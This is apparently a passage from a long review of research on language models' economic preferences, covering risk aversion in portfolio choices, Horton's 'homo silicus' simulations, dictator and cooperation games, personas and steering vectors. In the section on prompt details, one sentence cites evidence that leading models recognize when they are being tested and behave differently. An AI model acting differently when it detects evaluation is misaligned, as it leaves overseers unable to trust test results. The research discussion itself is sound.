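The open-weight models' scores fit this explanation well. Apart from Gemma 2, the larger a model's scale, the lower its independence score. The researchers also trained three versions of Llama 3.1 8B that differed only in target scale, and the independence score fell from 0.948 at a scale of 1 to 0.857 at 2 and 0.496 at 4. Buchanan and Foster instead link the low scores to position bias and write that independence and reflexivity "covary strongly", but the correlation across the twelve models in their table is only about 0.24.

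Scale also changes how the models compare on position bias. Llama 3.1 8B had the best reflexivity score, but on the main set of menus its bonus for the first position was worth about 4.5 units of utility. Gemma 4 had the worst score, but its average bonus, for the second position, was worth about 0.4 units. Position decided 4% of Gemma 4's choices between risk and return, the lowest share of any model, compared with 14% of Llama's.

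The experiment had no human participants, so it doesn't show whether people would do better. People are known to violate this axiom in the attraction effect, which *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* (2026) describes as a reversal of choice after a decoy is added to the menu. But that decoy is clearly worse than only one of the original options, which makes that option look good. The portfolio that Buchanan and Foster added was worse than both, so it gave no obvious reason to favour either.

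### Measuring and changing attitudes to risk

To estimate risk aversion, the researchers assumed that a portfolio with expected return μ and standard deviation σ, both in percent, has the utility

V = μ − β(μ² + σ²).

A chooser with β = 0 considers only expected return, and a higher β means a larger penalty for risk. Suppose a safer portfolio has an expected return of 6% and a standard deviation of 15%, and a riskier one has 12% and 35%. The riskier portfolio's expected return is 6 points higher, but its bracketed term is larger by 1,108, so a chooser prefers it only if β is below 6/1,108, or about 0.0054.

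All twelve estimates were above zero, so every model was averse to risk. They ranged from 0.0031 for Qwen 3 8B to 0.0114 for Ministral 3 8B, almost a fourfold difference. In the example, Qwen would choose the riskier portfolio and Ministral the safer one, so a client's investments could depend on which company's model answered.

Part of this difference comes from the wording of the prompt. When the researchers presented the same portfolios in a compact format, Ministral's risk-aversion estimate fell from 0.0114 to 0.0043, and Llama 3.1 8B's fell from 0.0091 to 0.00015, or almost no risk aversion. Gemma 4's estimate stayed between 0.0044 and 0.0050 under all three wordings tested. A stable attitude to risk is therefore plausible for some models, but Llama 3.1 8B's estimate applies only to a particular prompt. GPT-3.5's budget choices similarly depended on wording.

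Buchanan and Foster then tried to give Llama 3.1 8B a chosen attitude by fine-tuning it (adjusting its weights with further training). They picked a target β, calculated the logit gap it implied for each menu, and trained the model to bring its actual gap closer to the implied gap. For the two portfolios above, the bolder one's utility is higher by 1.0 units when β is 0.0045 and by 5.9 when β is 0.0001.

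On menus that were not used in training, the estimates were 0.004560 for the target of 0.0045 and 0.000087 for the target of 0.0001. The paper says that both targets lie within the 95% confidence intervals, but with its reported standard errors of 0.000017 and 0.000003, both fall outside. The misses are too small to matter for an investor, since they would change the comparison in the example by less than 0.1 units.

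The fine-tuned models also scored above 0.98 on reflexivity, and 0.800 and 0.948 on independence. These scores are weak evidence on whether a clear risk attitude makes a model more coherent, because the training directly penalized position bias, cycles and changes in the odds of choosing one option over another when a third was added. Without those penalties, the independence scores were 0.587 and 0.355. A model can therefore learn the intended tradeoff between risk and return and still react to irrelevant options. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2025) fine-tune models to have both economic and moral preferences.

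### Would reasoning or another subject change the results?

Buchanan and Foster measured the answer a model gives before it reasons. When they let four of the small models explain their reasoning first, the position bonus grew for all four. For Llama 3.1 8B it rose from 0.17 to 2.63 logits, and for Qwen 3 8B it changed from 0.30 in favour of the first option to 1.14 in favour of the second. The models' preferences also grew stronger, but by less than the bonus did.

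Asking for step-by-step reasoning did reduce position bias for almost all models on questions with correct answers. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, moved the correct answer between positions A and D in a multiple-choice exam and measured the difference between a model's best and worst accuracy. With reasoning, the difference fell from 6.6 points to 5.0 for Qwen 3 8B and from 8.1 to 1.5 for the much larger DeepSeek-V4. Reasoning can lead a model to the correct answer, so that position has little effect on its choice. A choice between more return and less risk has no correct answer, which may be why reasoning didn't help the small models in the portfolio task.

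Models trained to reason may behave differently. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, gave 20 models choices between gambles with stated payoffs and probabilities. The leading reasoning models, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, hardly reacted to the order of the options and chose much like a player who cares only about the expected payoff. The order strongly influenced conversational models, including Claude 4.5 Haiku. The risk aversion in Buchanan and Foster's results may therefore be weak or absent in reasoning models, although three pairs of gambles are a narrow basis for that conclusion.

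Consistency also depends on what the models are choosing between. In a song-choice task in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026), position bias was low for most models and higher for people. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) found less consistency than the portfolio experiment did when it asked seven open-weight models to compare jokes, people in moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes. It tested a stricter condition than ordinary transitivity: if a model chooses X over Y 70% of the time and Y over Z 80% of the time, it must choose X over Z at least 80% of the time. The models violated this condition more than independent noise around a single ranking could explain, even with the wording and order held fixed. They included Gemma 4 31B, even though it scored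 0.968 for transitivity on portfolios.

The age and size of the models also limit the portfolio results. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini date from 2024, and most of the open-weight models are small enough to run on a single powerful computer. Stronger models were available by the time of the experiment.

### Delegating a close decision

Someone who delegates a decision can't specify every tradeoff in advance, so the model's default preference determines whatever the instructions leave open. In Buchanan and Foster's experiment, that default was reliable when one portfolio was plainly better, but the models' ranking was much easier to change when the portfolios were similar in value, which is when a client might most want a considered judgment.

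The strength of a preference matters even when the ranking stays the same. It doesn't affect the choice if the software always takes the option with the highest logit. But if the software samples at temperature 1, narrowing the logit gap between two options from 2 to 0.5 lowers the chance of choosing the preferred one from 88% to 62%. Unstable preference strength also makes the model's probabilities a poor measure of confidence. If a company lets a model handle clear cases and passes close ones to a human adviser, adding a worthless third fund could make a close case look clear, so it would never reach the adviser.

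A seller could exploit this by putting a favoured product first or adding a useless alternative. Ratings, prices and persuasive nudges can also sway models that shop for a user. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) tested 17 models in more than 80,000 trials and found that these influences changed the models' choices far more than people's. The order of options may matter more in longer lists. In *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026), most models chose mainly from the early part of a list of 160 candidates.

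A client can protect against the order effect by asking each question twice with the options swapped. If the model picks the same position both times, it has no clear preference between the options, and the client needs to decide or give more specific instructions. To detect the effect of a third option, the client would also have to compare the answers with and without it.

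## Models as simulated economic agents: the homo silicus experiments

Buchanan and Foster studied a model's own preferences, but other economists use the same kind of experiment to learn about people. In *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, Horton (2023) proposed using a language model as a stand-in for a human participant. He called the stand-in *homo silicus*, a play on *homo economicus*. Economists give *homo economicus*, a payoff-maximizing player, an income, some information and a set of preferences, then deduce what it would do. Horton writes the same things into a prompt and observes what the model chooses.

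Horton argues that a language model is an implicit model of people because developers design it to respond to a situation much as a person would, and train it on text in which people discuss what to buy, how to bargain and what to pay a worker. He treats simulations as a way to try out ideas and designs first, with human experiments still needed to establish facts about people. His full set of simulations cost about $50 to run.

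A longer version from February 2026, written with Filippas and Manning, gives more emphasis to theory. An economist can state an assumption as an instruction, such as to care only about the total payoff, and have the model apply it in any situation that words can describe. The researchers have a stake in the method because they also release software for running such experiments and host their own code on the Expected Parrot website.

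### Six choices between two divisions

Charness and Rabin (2002), in *Understanding Social Preferences*, paid participants in Barcelona and Berkeley, most of them students, to choose between pairs of fixed divisions. Horton gave GPT-3 six of their dictator games. He ran each game without a persona and with each of three personas, which told the model to care only about its own payoff, about fairness between the players, or about their total payoff. The table lists the chooser's payoff first. The last three columns show the choices of text-davinci-003, the most capable GPT-3 model in the experiment.

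| Left | Right | People choosing left | Selfish persona | Fair persona | Efficiency persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 / 400 | 400 / 750 | 31% | Right | Left | Right |
| 400 / 400 | 375 / 750 | 52% | Left | Left | Right |
| 200 / 800 | 0 / 0 | 100% | Left | Left | Left |
| 600 / 300 | 500 / 700 | 67% | Left | Right | Right |
| 700 / 200 | 600 / 600 | 27% | Left | Right | Right |
| 800 / 0 | 400 / 400 | 78% | Left | Right | Equal totals |

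The model followed its instructions almost exactly, though two of its choices were less obvious. In the first game, the chooser gets 400 either way, and the selfish persona picked the option that gave the other player 350 more. In the third, the only equal division leaves both players with nothing, and the fair persona took 200 and left the other player 800. None of the 36 people in that game chose the equal division either, so the model may have interpreted fairness as people do.

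Without a persona, text-davinci-003 chose whichever option had the higher total payoff, as a social planner would. The six games are a weak test of that description, because a perfectly generous player would make the same choices in the five where the totals differ. So would a player who always picks the second option unless it pays nothing.

Only the most capable of the four models could take on a preference from an instruction. The three less capable GPT-3 models ignored the personas and always chose left, except that one always chose right when it had no persona. Left is never worse for the chooser in these games, so the choices could reflect selfishness, but they could equally come from position bias, as Horton acknowledges.

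### Building a population out of personas

People disagreed in five of the six games, but the choices of a model with a fixed persona hardly vary. Horton therefore looked for the mix of personas whose combined choices came closest to the proportions of people who chose each option. The best mix was about 52% selfish, 32% efficiency-minded and 15% fairness-minded.

The fit is rough, with an average error of 16 percentage points over the six games. These weights make sense only if the efficiency persona chose the even split in the last game. In that case, only the selfish persona chose left in any of the last three games, so every possible mixture predicts the same share of left choices in all three. The best mixture predicts 52%, while the human shares were 67%, 27% and 78%.

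Charness and Rabin's own formula shows what the mixture lacks. If the chooser gets b and the other player gets a, the chooser's utility is

- ρa + (1 − ρ)b when the chooser is ahead
- σa + (1 − σ)b when the chooser is behind.

Someone with ρ = 0.25 and σ = 0 cares somewhat about people who have less and not at all about people who have more. This person values 700 / 200 at 0.25 × 200 + 0.75 × 700 = 575, and so prefers the even split of 600. But they value 600 / 300 at 525 and 500 / 700 at only 500, so here they refuse to make the same sacrifice of 100 to raise the other player's payoff by 400. They also prefer 800 / 0 to an even split of 400, and so side with the human majority in all three games. Charness and Rabin found that people were far less willing to make the sacrifice when it would leave them with less than the other player, and none of the three personas captures that.

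The 2026 version uses newer models, fits a mixture of personas to the dictator games, and then tests that mixture on games with two stages. In one of these, player A can choose 500 for each player or let player B decide whether A gets 800 and B gets 200 or both get nothing. Even a selfish A's best choice depends on whether B would destroy the money out of spite. Among people, 9% of B players did. The mixture predicted human choices in the two-stage games far better than models without personas did. This is stronger evidence than the original fit because the weights came from different games, although both sets of games involve the same motives and come from the same source.

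Horton's other replications mostly agree with human results in direction:

- **Fair prices:** When a shop raised the price of snow shovels from $15 to $20 after a storm, only the moderate and libertarian personas of text-davinci-003 found it acceptable, whereas 82% of people in a 1986 survey had called it unfair.
- **Status quo bias:** The same model chose a division of a safety budget far more often when the prompt presented it as the existing one.
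- **Minimum wage:** Across 43 models, a minimum wage led simulated employers to hire more experienced workers, as it had led real employers to do.
- **Complexity:** Five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, valued complicated but certain payments much as they valued lotteries, a pattern that the economist Ryan Oprea had found in people.

The shovel result also depends on wording. In the 2026 version, socialist and libertarian personas gave average ratings that differed by 2.3 points on a four-point scale. After the researchers translated the prompt into other languages and back into English, the gap fell to 1.4 points, and liberal personas were no longer stricter than moderates.

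### ChatGPT against 108,314 people

Mei, Xie and colleagues (2024) made a much larger comparison with people in *A Turing test of whether AI chatbots are behaviorally similar to humans*. They had versions of ChatGPT answer a personality questionnaire and play games that measure trust, fairness, risk aversion and cooperation, then compared the responses with those of 108,314 people from more than 50 countries. Some of the game data came from the platform of MobLab, a company that employs one of the researchers.

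Their version of the Turing test checks whether a chatbot's choice can be distinguished from that of a randomly drawn person. According to a Santa Fe Institute summary, GPT-3's behavior was detectably non-human, but GPT-4's was not. When GPT-4 differed from the typical person, it was usually more generous or more cooperative.

A model can pass this test without behaving like a population of people. Suppose half of all people give $50 in some game and the others give widely varying amounts. A player who always gives $50 will never look unusual in a comparison of single choices, but 100 copies of that player would show none of the variety found among 100 people. A University of Michigan article about the study describes ChatGPT's preferences as much narrower than the human range.

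Mei and colleagues also estimated the chatbots' preferences from their choices, and found that the chatbots act as if maximizing an average of their own and their partner's payoffs. Taken literally, that gives the partner's payoff a weight of one half, close to the weight that Chen and colleagues fitted to GPT-3.5's budget choices. Maximizing the average of two payoffs also maximizes their sum, which is what text-davinci-003 appeared to do without a persona.

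A rule of maximizing the players' plain average payoff makes clear predictions only in games where their choices change the total. In a public-goods game, it implies contributing everything whenever the multiplier is above 1. But when a dictator divides $100, the average is $50 however the money is split, so the rule gives no reason to prefer an even split to keeping everything and cannot by itself explain a model that reliably gives half.

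### A game with no typical answer

In the 11–20 money request game, each of two players asks for a whole-number amount from 11 to 20 and receives it. A player who asks for exactly one less than the other gets a bonus of 20. A player who expects the other to ask for 20 should therefore ask for 19 and collect 39, one who expects 19 should ask for 18, and so on. A player's request roughly indicates how many steps of reasoning about the other player they used.

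Whatever most people ask for, asking for one less pays better, so no single request is right for everyone. If all players maximize their expected payoff and anticipate each other correctly, the stable outcome is a mixture in which 5% ask for 20, 10% for 19, 15% for 18, 20% for 17, and 25% each for 16 and 15. With these shares, each of the six requests earns 20 on average. For instance, a request for 17 earns 17 plus a 15% chance of the bonus, which adds 3 on average. A good simulation of people playing this game has to reproduce a spread of answers, so a model can't succeed by always giving the most typical one.

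Gao, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Take caution in using LLMs as human surrogates*, tested eight popular models on this game and found that even among advanced approaches, nearly all failed to reproduce the human distribution. The failures had no common cause and varied unpredictably with the prompt's language, the role it assigned and the models' safeguards, so researchers could not correct for them in advance. This is a serious problem for simulating a new experiment, because there are no human results to check the simulation against.

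### Three small models and 121 games

Cera Palatsi, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation*, reached a more favourable conclusion. Their human data came from more than 500 visitors to a games festival in Barcelona in 2014. In each game, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each player gets 10 points if both cooperate and 5 if both defect. If only one cooperates, the cooperator gets S and the defector gets T. Varying S from 0 to 10 and T from 5 to 15 produces 121 games, including the prisoner's dilemma, in which defecting earns more points whatever the other player does.

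The researchers gave the same games to three small open models, without personas. People cooperated 48% of the time, compared with 40% for Llama-3.1-8B, 57% for Qwen2.5-7B and 72% for Mistral-7B. Llama's pattern of cooperation across games was the closest to people's, while Qwen's choices were close to the game-theoretic prediction for payoff-maximizing players.

Llama's success depended heavily on how the researchers obtained its answers. When it had to state its choice directly, its cooperation looked almost random. A pattern emerged when the prompt guided it through reasoning steps, but that pattern closely resembled the human one only after the researchers used Qwen to check the reasoning and filter the replies. The human sample, by contrast, included 12% who followed no consistent rule. Each refinement also gave the researchers another chance to match results they already had. They then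 simulated games outside the original range and registered the results as hypotheses for future studies. The "predict" in the title refers to these forecasts, which still have to be tested against how people play.

A match in cooperation rates can also hide a difference in who cooperates. An earlier analysis of the festival data had sorted players into types:

| Type | Share of people | Cooperates when |
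|---|---|---|
| Envious | 30% | S is at least T |
| Pessimist | 21% | S is above 5 |
| Optimist | 20% | T is below 10 |
| Trustful | 17% | Always |
| Undefined | 12% | At random |

In the game with S = 3 and T = 12, a prisoner's dilemma, only the trustful players and about half of the undefined ones cooperate, which is roughly 23% of people. A model that cooperates at random in 23% of its replies has the same average, but it doesn't simulate any trustful player who would also cooperate in the next game. Cera Palatsi and colleagues say they aim to match the overall pattern, not to simulate individuals.

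### Telling a model to be selfless or ruthless

Personas work best when a researcher wants a particular kind of player. In *The machine psychology of cooperation*, Phelps and Russell (2025) tested how reliably three versions of GPT-3.5 act out assigned personas. They used ordinary language to describe five kinds of character: altruistic, cooperative, selfish, competitive and a control with none of these traits. Examples include a "selfless philanthropist" and a "ruthless equities trader". Each character played a one-shot dictator game and a repeated prisoner's dilemma against opponents with different strategies. The design produced 32,400 observations, which the researchers treat as equivalent to 450 human participants.

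The altruistic and cooperative characters were the most generous, followed by the control, and the selfish and competitive characters gave and cooperated least. The model turned a description of a character into amounts of money and moves in a game, though the description specified neither. Personas also have strong effects in later dictator-game experiments.

The more specific predictions did less well, and the data convincingly supported only three of the ten hypotheses: altruistic and cooperative characters cooperated more than selfish and competitive ones, cooperation was higher in repeated games, and the two kinder characters responded to what their opponent did. The three versions of GPT-3.5 also differed somewhat. Telling the model to be kind therefore made it more cooperative, but did not reliably produce the strategy a kind person would use against a particular opponent.

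### Did the models already know the results?

The training text of a large model probably includes famous experiments, so a model that replicates their results could be reciting them. Horton checked this by asking text-davinci-003 what shares of people had chosen left in four of Charness and Rabin's games. It gave 59%, 57%, 43% and 16%, but the correct figures were 31%, 78%, 100% and 52%, so it couldn't recite the results. It could still have learned in general that people often give up a little to help others a lot, and Horton concedes that the concern grows as models become more capable.

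The 2026 version uses the experiment on complicated payments to address the concern that models copy published results. Oprea's paper became widely known only in 2024, and the researchers added probabilities and personas that were not in it. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek mostly valued the payments correctly, but made the errors typical of people when the prompt told them they were "very bad at math". Horton and his coauthors found no published result of this kind that the models could have copied.

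They also argue that memorization can be useful. A student who has memorized the definition of an equilibrium can solve new games, while one who has memorized only the answer to one game will fail when the payoffs change. This is a good reply for someone who wants to predict human behavior, but it does not help someone who wants to learn about a model's values, because a model that applies published findings about human fairness has shown only that it knows about fairness.

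### Too little variety

The lack of variety in ChatGPT's choices also appears outside games. In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2022) had models simulate people estimating quantities. Guesses from a human crowd vary widely, but their average is often good. Some of the models, including ChatGPT and GPT-4, gave inhumanly accurate answers, which left no errors to average out.

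Horton replies that a language model works more like a random number generator than like an average. A model trained on numbers drawn evenly between 0 and 1 would return numbers from across that range, rather than always 0.5. A model can therefore in principle reproduce the whole range of human answers, but text-davinci-003 showed no such variation until Horton supplied personas. The 2026 version cites a study by Manning and Horton in which personas based on social preferences improved predictions, while giving simulated players hobbies or favourite television shows did little. It also warns that demographic personas may turn into caricatures. To reproduce human differences, a researcher therefore needs a sound theory of how people differ, and human data from a related experiment to set the proportion of each persona.

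### One change in the prompt can change several assumptions

An experiment isolates a cause by changing one thing and holding everything else fixed. George Gui and Olivier Toubia argued in 2023 that changing one detail in a prompt may not do this. A prompt leaves most of the situation unstated, and a model may fill in the missing details differently when that detail changes.

In Horton's minimum-wage experiment, a language model plays an employer choosing between two applicants for a dishwashing job, only one of whom has experience. If the experienced applicant asks for $17 an hour and the other for $13, a minimum wage of $15 raises the lower request to $15. Experience then costs $2 extra an hour instead of $4, which makes the experienced applicant more attractive. But the prompt shows only the two requests and doesn't mention the minimum wage, so the model may infer from the higher request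 that dishwashers in the area generally earn more. The change in hiring would then reflect both the smaller wage gap and a different assumption about the local labour market.

The results are consistent with this. When the prompt gave no further information, the minimum wage raised the average hired worker's pay by $1.31 an hour and their experience by about one month. When the prompt stated that the typical wage was $12, the effects grew to $1.98 and about three months.

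Horton, Filippas and Manning reply that people fill in missing details too. A human manager who sees higher requests may also conclude that wages are higher. They therefore treat the issue as one of external validity (whether a result carries over to other settings), which every experiment faces. The reply is partly right, because the researchers did measure the effect of changing the prompt. But the simulation is evidence about people only if the model's assumptions about the unstated details change in the same way as people's, and checking this requires an experiment with people.

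Stating more details leaves the model less to guess, but it can make the purpose of the experiment obvious. Psychologists usually hide that purpose from participants so that they don't adjust their behavior to it. *LLM-based Human Simulations Have Not Yet Been Reliable* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that leading models can recognize when they are being tested, infer the intended task and behave differently as a result.

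### Simulating a preference and having one

*BehaviorBench* distinguishes between using AI to study people and using the methods of behavioral science to study AI. Horton's project is of the first kind. He writes in a footnote that he is proposing language models "as an indirect way to study humans", so the success or failure of his simulations is not meant to show what the models themselves value. A model can simulate many people well without sharing any of their preferences. Text-davinci-003 made selfish choices when Horton added one sentence to the prompt and fair choices when he added a different one, so at most one of these sets of choices could reflect the model's own preferences.

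Simulation can conflict with the coherence that the budget experiments tested for. Suppose a model perfectly imitates a population in which half the people are selfish and half are perfectly generous, and each fresh session draws one of them at random. Take two budget rounds from Andreoni and Miller's experiment, with 60 tokens each. In round one the model plays a selfish person, keeping $6 and giving the other player nothing. In round two it plays a generous person, keeping nothing and giving the other player $6. In each round it could have had the other round's outcome for 30 tokens, so the pooled choices violate GARP and have a CCEI of only 0.50. The violation arises because the analysis treats two simulated people, each perfectly coherent, as one chooser.

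If a model holds one persona through all 25 rounds, it can score a CCEI of 1, but the score then reflects the character in the prompt rather than the model itself. This was partly true in the GPT-3.5 experiment.

It is hard to say what would show that a model has a preference. *The Machine Psychology of Cooperation* (2023), the preprint of Phelps and Russell's paper, calls it debatable whether a language model does more than react to the latest prompt, whereas a person may enter a conversation to accomplish something. If a model only reacts, then even the choices it makes without a persona are reactions to the wording of the question.

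A less demanding standard is whether tendencies persist across many prompts and roles, especially where the instructions leave the choice open. The selfish persona's choice in the first of Horton's six games is a small example. The instruction to care only about its own payoff gave the model no reason to prefer either option, and it chose the one that was better for the other player. This could be a remnant of the model's default behavior. It could also be how the model predicts a self-interested person would act when generosity doesn't reduce their own payoff, since most of Charness and Rabin's participants made the same choice.

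## The dictator game: equal splits and how easily they change

Many models give away half the money in the dictator game, though the rules don't require it, so the equal split is a good candidate for a preference that a model keeps across prompts and roles. It looks like inequality aversion, a willingness to accept a lower payoff to reduce the gap between one's own and another player's. In the Federal Reserve working paper *What Do LLMs Want?*, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) measured this aversion in open-weight models and then tried several ways to change it.

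### What an equal split implies

The standard model of inequality aversion comes from a 1999 paper by Fehr and Schmidt. A player who receives x while the other player receives y has the utility

U = x − a × max(x − y, 0) − b × max(y − x, 0).

The weight a measures how much the player dislikes being ahead, and b measures how much the player dislikes being behind. Only one penalty can apply at a time.

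Suppose the pot is 10 and a is 0.6. Keeping everything puts the player 10 ahead, so it is worth 10 − 0.6 × 10 = 4. An equal split leaves no gap and is worth 5, so the player shares. If a is 0.4, keeping everything is worth 6, so the player keeps everything. In general, each unit given away costs the player 1 and narrows the gap by 2, which changes utility by 2a − 1. A player with a above one half gives until the payoffs are equal, and a player with a below one half gives nothing. Giving more than half is never worthwhile, because the player then both loses money and falls behind.

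An equal split therefore shows only that a is at least one half, since players with weights of 0.51 and 0.9 both choose it. The formula also cannot explain a gift of 28%, the human average, unless a is exactly one half. That average must come from a mixture of different players, or from people who care about something other than the gap.

### What the models gave

Cook and colleagues tested ten models released in 2024 and 2025, from the small Mistral v0.3 to Llama 4 Maverick. Their version of the game unusually lets the recipient accept or reject the offer, but the first player keeps the whole pot after a rejection. Rejection cannot hurt the first player, so a payoff-maximizing first player still offers nothing.

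The researchers described the game in three ways: the model divides the pot with the user, plays "Player A" against "Player B", or only advises Player A. Each model gave about 120 answers. The table shows the average share offered and the fitted weights. The shares are estimates from the paper's regressions for prompts that didn't ask for a rationale, and the weights are converted from the logarithms the paper reports.

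| Model | Advising Player A | Dividing with the user | Playing Player A | a (ahead) | b (behind) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 0% | 0% | 0% | – | – |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2% | 20% | 2% | 0.17 | 3.3 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1% | 46% | 45% | 2.6 | 2.3 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 1% | 16% | 44% | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 6% | 29% | 51% | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| Mistral v0.3 | 44% | 49% | 49% | 1.8 | 1.7 |
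| OLMo 2 | 53% | 51% | 54% | 3.7 | 1.1 |
| Phi 4 | 52% | 54% | 45% | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning | 30% | 36% | 44% | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning Plus | 35% | 34% | 47% | 2.0 | 1.9 |

Eight of the ten models offered close to half when they played Player A. The size of the pot made no meaningful difference. Gemma 3 always offered nothing, so the researchers couldn't estimate its weights.

The adviser prompt also tells the model that Player A's objective is to get as many points as possible, so Mistral Small and Llama 4 may simply have followed this instruction when they recommended low offers. OLMo 2 and Phi 4 recommended giving away more than half despite it, which is hard to explain as fairness on the models' part. They may have misunderstood the game or have a tendency to answer "half".

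Cook and colleagues suggest that human-feedback training, which rewards answers that people rate highly, may push models toward whatever seems fair or pleasing. A model trained to please the user should be most generous when the user is the recipient, but the two Mistral Small models gave the user much less than they gave Player B.

Another doubt is that some models may have responded to the more famous ultimatum game. Phi 4's explanation for offering 40% was that people commonly accept offers of 40% to 50%. Gemma 3 offered nothing, and its explanation described this as a bet that the other player would accept. Both explanations assume that the other player can refuse, which is true in the ultimatum game but not in the dictator game. They only suggest a mix-up, because a model's stated reasons need not match how it reached its answer.

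In a "pie game", used as a check, one player divides the pot and the other chooses which part to take. Even a selfish player does best by dividing equally, and the eight models tested answered close to half. Gemma 3 went from giving nothing in the dictator game to half in the pie game, which is useful evidence that it responds to the rules. The check reveals little about OLMo 2, because it answered about half in both games.

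### How strong is the aversion to inequality?

The fitted weights are more precise than equal splits alone could justify. Cook and colleagues obtained them with the softmax rule, which makes the probability of an offer proportional to exp(v/λ), where v is the Fehr-Schmidt utility of the offer, measured as a share of the pot, and λ is the amount of random noise. Under this rule, unequal offers also help to estimate the weights, because noise should produce them more often when a player minds them less.

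This still can't separate a, b and λ. Offering a tenth of the pot less than half lowers v by 0.1 × (2a − 1), and offering a tenth more than half lowers it by 0.1 × (1 + 2b). The probabilities depend only on these two amounts divided by λ. The data therefore determine only those two ratios, and many combinations of a, b and λ produce the same ratios.

For Phi 4, the paper reports estimates of a = 1.48, b = 1.82 and λ = 0.313, but a = 0.71, b = 0 and λ = 0.067 give exactly the same probability for every offer. Under either set, each step of a tenth below one half multiplies the probability by 0.53, and each step above multiplies it by 0.23. The paper cites its small estimates of λ as a sign that the formula explains the choices well, but the choices don't determine λ either.

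The larger weights are also implausible. A player with a above 1 would rather destroy some of its own money than be ahead. At a = 1.5, keeping the whole pot of 10 is worth −5 to the player, which is worse than both players getting nothing. The experiment never gave the models the option to destroy money.

The data do set a minimum for a. Eight models have an estimate of a above one half. If b cannot be negative, the lowest value of a that fits their data as well as the reported one ranges from 0.70 for Mistral Small 3.1 to 1.49 for OLMo 2. Cook and colleagues compare their estimates with human values of about 0.42 and 0.49, which they take from a 2022 meta-analysis by Nunnari and Pozzi. They use α and β for the opposite weights from Fehr and Schmidt, so they may have matched the human figures to the wrong weights. The comparison for a holds either way, because both human figures are below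 one half. These eight models therefore seem more averse to being ahead than the average person, though the margin is much less certain than the table suggests.

Giving the same share whatever the size of the pot also doesn't show that the models weighed the payoffs, because a model that always writes 0.5 would do the same. A stronger test would vary how much each dollar given away is worth to the recipient, as the budget-choice task does.

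### The same payoffs described as a trade

Cook and colleagues then hid the game inside other situations, a method they call prompt masking. In one prompt, a currency trader holds a position worth $100,000 and may offer it to an institutional buyer at a discount of p. If the buyer accepts, the trader gets (1 − p) × $100,000, and if not, the trader sells at the full market price. The choice of p has the same consequences for the trader as in the dictator game. In other prompts, someone sells leftover yen to a friend or an acquaintance, or a landlord may reduce a tenant's rent.

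Offers generally fell in the disguised versions. As an adviser, OLMo 2 recommended giving 53% in the undisguised game, but a 39% discount in the yen problem (17% when it also had to give its reasons) and only a few percent in the trading problem. Since it gave advice in all these cases, a change in role can't explain the drop. Both Llama 4 models offered nothing in the trading and yen problems, but this is less informative because they had already offered almost nothing as advisers in the undisguised game.

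Two models didn't follow the pattern. Phi 4 still recommended selling the yen at a 53% discount, even though the exchange service would have paid the full price. Gemma 3, which gave nothing in the dictator game, put the rent reduction at 12% to 13%. Renting has its own customs, so the new description may have replaced one norm with another. One of the two rent prompts called for a tenant's forecast of the landlord's offer rather than a choice.

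This framing effect suggests that the models' fairness is only a response to the wording of a well-known game. Any utility function that depends only on the two payoffs, including Fehr and Schmidt's, predicts the same choice in every version. The fitted weights therefore don't predict how a model will behave in a trade.

But a fair person would also treat these situations differently, without being inconsistent. In the dictator game, the pot belongs to neither player and the prompt requires them to divide it. The trader already owns the currency, and the buyer is an institution that expects to pay the market price. In the norm-based formula of Niszczota and Antoniou, the norm is half in the dictator game and zero in the currency trade. Cook and colleagues also cite experiments in which people gave less when the recipient was more anonymous or socially distant.

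This explains the trading result well, but not the rest of the evidence. For all five models with reported results, the discounts for a best friend and an acquaintance differed by no more than about 2 percentage points, although a fair chooser might be expected to give the friend a better price. Mistral Small 3.1 gave the user 16% and Player B 44%, although both prompts involve dividing a pot with another player. Responses to small changes like these are better evidence against a stable concern for fairness than the drop to zero in a currency trade. The most useful comparison would change only the vocabulary and keep the recipient and the ownership of the money the same.

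Some of the equal splits in the undisguised game may also come from memorized accounts of how people play it. The researchers examined the models' written reasoning and concluded that masking works at least partly by making the models less likely to draw on the academic literature.

### Personas and steering vectors

Personas had much less effect than masking. Cook and colleagues used 60 fictional Americans from a public dataset as personas, each with a short biography and details such as age, occupation and city, and collected about 25,000 answers from each of seven models. The persona and its place in the prompt together explained 65% of the variation in Gemma 3's offers, but no more than 6% for any other model. With a persona, Gemma 3 usually gave something, though often less than other models. Moving the persona between the system prompt and the user prompt changed Gemma 3's average offer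 by about 19 percentage points.

Most models still preferred fair splits and adapted their explanations to the character. Mistral Small 3.1, playing an accountant, offered 45% and cited professional values. These personas described who a person was, whereas those used by Horton and by Phelps and Russell stated or strongly implied what the person wanted. A model can take "care only about your own payoff" as an instruction, but a model told to play a secretary in Dallas could reasonably be generous or selfish.

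The researchers also changed the models' internal activations directly. They wrote pairs of prompts that were identical except for a few words, such as "rationally optimizing agent" in one and "fair and equitable agent" in the other. They compared the model's activations for the two prompts in each pair to find a direction associated with the difference, known as a steering vector or control vector. They then multiplied this vector by a chosen strength and added it to the activations while the model answered. A positive strength pushed the model toward self-interest and a negative one toward fairness.

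All the training pairs used the currency-trading problem, but the vector also changed offers in the ordinary dictator game. Positive strengths moved offers toward zero and negative strengths moved them toward half. Even Gemma 3 made equal offers when the negative strength was large enough. The shifts were slight in the trading problem itself, probably because its wording already favoured self-interest so strongly.

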